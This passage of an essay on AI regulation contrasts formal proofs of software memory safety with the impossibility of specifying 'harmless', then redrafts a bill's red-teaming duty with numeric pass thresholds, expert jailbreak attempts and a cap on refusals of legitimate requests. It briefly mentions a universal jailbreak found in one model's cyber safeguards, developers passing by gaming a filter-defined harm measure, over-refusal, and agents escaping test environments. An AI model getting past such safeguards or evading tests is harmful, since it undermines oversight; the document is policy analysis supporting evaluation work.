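One of the properties is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, whatever the input, up to a set size. A memory error happens when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers often use such errors to take over a computer. In simplified form, the specification is:

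for every input x of at most n bytes, and every step t of the program, address(x, t) ∈ permitted(x, t).

Here address(x, t) is the memory location the program uses at step t, and permitted(x, t) is the set of locations it may use. Even if n were only 20, there would be about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs, which is far too many to test, but the proof covers all of them.

The proof of memory safety doesn't cover longer inputs, programs with several threads, or other programs that use the library differently. It holds only if the mathematical description of the chip is correct. It also doesn't show that the library does its job, since an image library could be proved memory-safe and still turn every photograph upside down.

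Every term in that specification refers to something inside the computer. Try to write the same line for "harmless":

for every conversation c and every answer a the model could give, not Harm(c, a).

Harm cannot be determined from c and a alone, because it also depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer. For example, a hospital's security staff and a blackmailer could send the same request for an explanation of how to get past the hospital's login page. The explanation would be useful to the staff but dangerous if the blackmailer got it. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into several that each look harmless.

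A developer could define Harm as "whatever our filter flags" and perhaps one day prove that its model never triggers the filter. The proof would apply only to the filter's definition of harm, so, like a high score from a reward model, it would not rule out harms that the measure misses.

Proofs are much more promising for the software around a model than for the model itself. Engineers can specify a claim like "The test environment cannot open a connection to any computer outside this list" because it is about ordinary software and hardware. A regulator worried about agents escaping from tests could reasonably start asking for proofs of such claims, and for statistical evidence about what the model says.

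### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a bill contains this duty: "Before release, the developer shall conduct red teaming of the model." A developer could comply in an afternoon. Here is a redraft for the hacking risk alone:

1. A developer may release a model only if an approved assessor finds that members of the public cannot readily use it to break into computers.
2. The finding shall cover the version to be released, with its safeguards and every tool that customers can connect to it, in the developer's five most-used languages. Retrained versions need a new finding.
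3. The assessor may make the finding only if
   - (a) the model produces a working break-in for at most 1 of 4,750 requests, drawn at random from a collection the developer has not seen;
   - (b) three experienced teams, each spending 400 working hours, find no method that produces working break-ins for more than half of 100 further requests; and
   - (c) the model refuses at most 5 per cent of 300 legitimate programming and security requests.
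4. The developer shall declare what the finding takes for granted, with reasons and with the observations that would prove each assumption wrong.
5. The regulator shall choose the assessor and pay it from a levy on developers. The regulator shall receive the complete report and decide what to withhold from the public version.
6. A developer whose model fails shall not release it until a changed version passes with fresh requests. The public report shall list every attempt. If the finding ceases to hold after release, the developer shall tell the regulator within 72 hours and restrict the affected ability until the model passes again.

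Paragraph 1 names the property, and paragraph 2 names the conditions. The regulator would set up practice computers with known flaws, so the test would measure whether a break-in works and no one would have to argue about whether an answer was "harmful".

The odd number in 3(a) is a variation on the rule of three. Demanding no failures in 3,000 requests is hard on good models, and allowing one failure in a larger sample gives the same protection with fewer false alarms:

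| Passing rule | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| At most one in 4,750 | 5% | 92% |

Attackers look for requests that work better than those in the collection, so paragraph 3(b) measures how well the safeguards withstand skilled attempts to get past them. Paragraph 3(c), which borrows from China's standard, stops a developer from passing by making the assistant useless.

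Some of today's best models might fail 3(b). UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, although four outside teams found none that met OpenAI's criteria in GPT-6 Astra. Legislators would have to decide whether to keep such models off the market. They could start with 40 hours per team and raise the figure every year, as Russell says nuclear regulators tightened their limits on accidents.

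The developer can afford the direct cost. Three teams working 400 hours each, plus 200 hours for the assessor's report, would cost $420,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. That is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million a year. If each team has five members, the attacks take two weeks and the whole process perhaps a month.

But this clause covers only one risk in one version. Doing the same for ten such risks in six major versions a year would cost about $25 million, or 5 per cent of that company's revenue, not counting the cost of delay. Drafters would need a shorter test for small updates, though the GPT-4o episode shows that a "small" update can go badly wrong.

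The regulator's costs are harder to cover. Ten developers on that schedule would produce 600 reports a year. If one official needs two weeks to check a report, the work would occupy about 27 people full-time. The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 staff in total at the start of enforcement. Other staff would have to maintain the practice computers and write new requests, because developers can train on requests they have already seen. The regulator would also need lawyers, because the first company to fail by a single break-in would probably sue.
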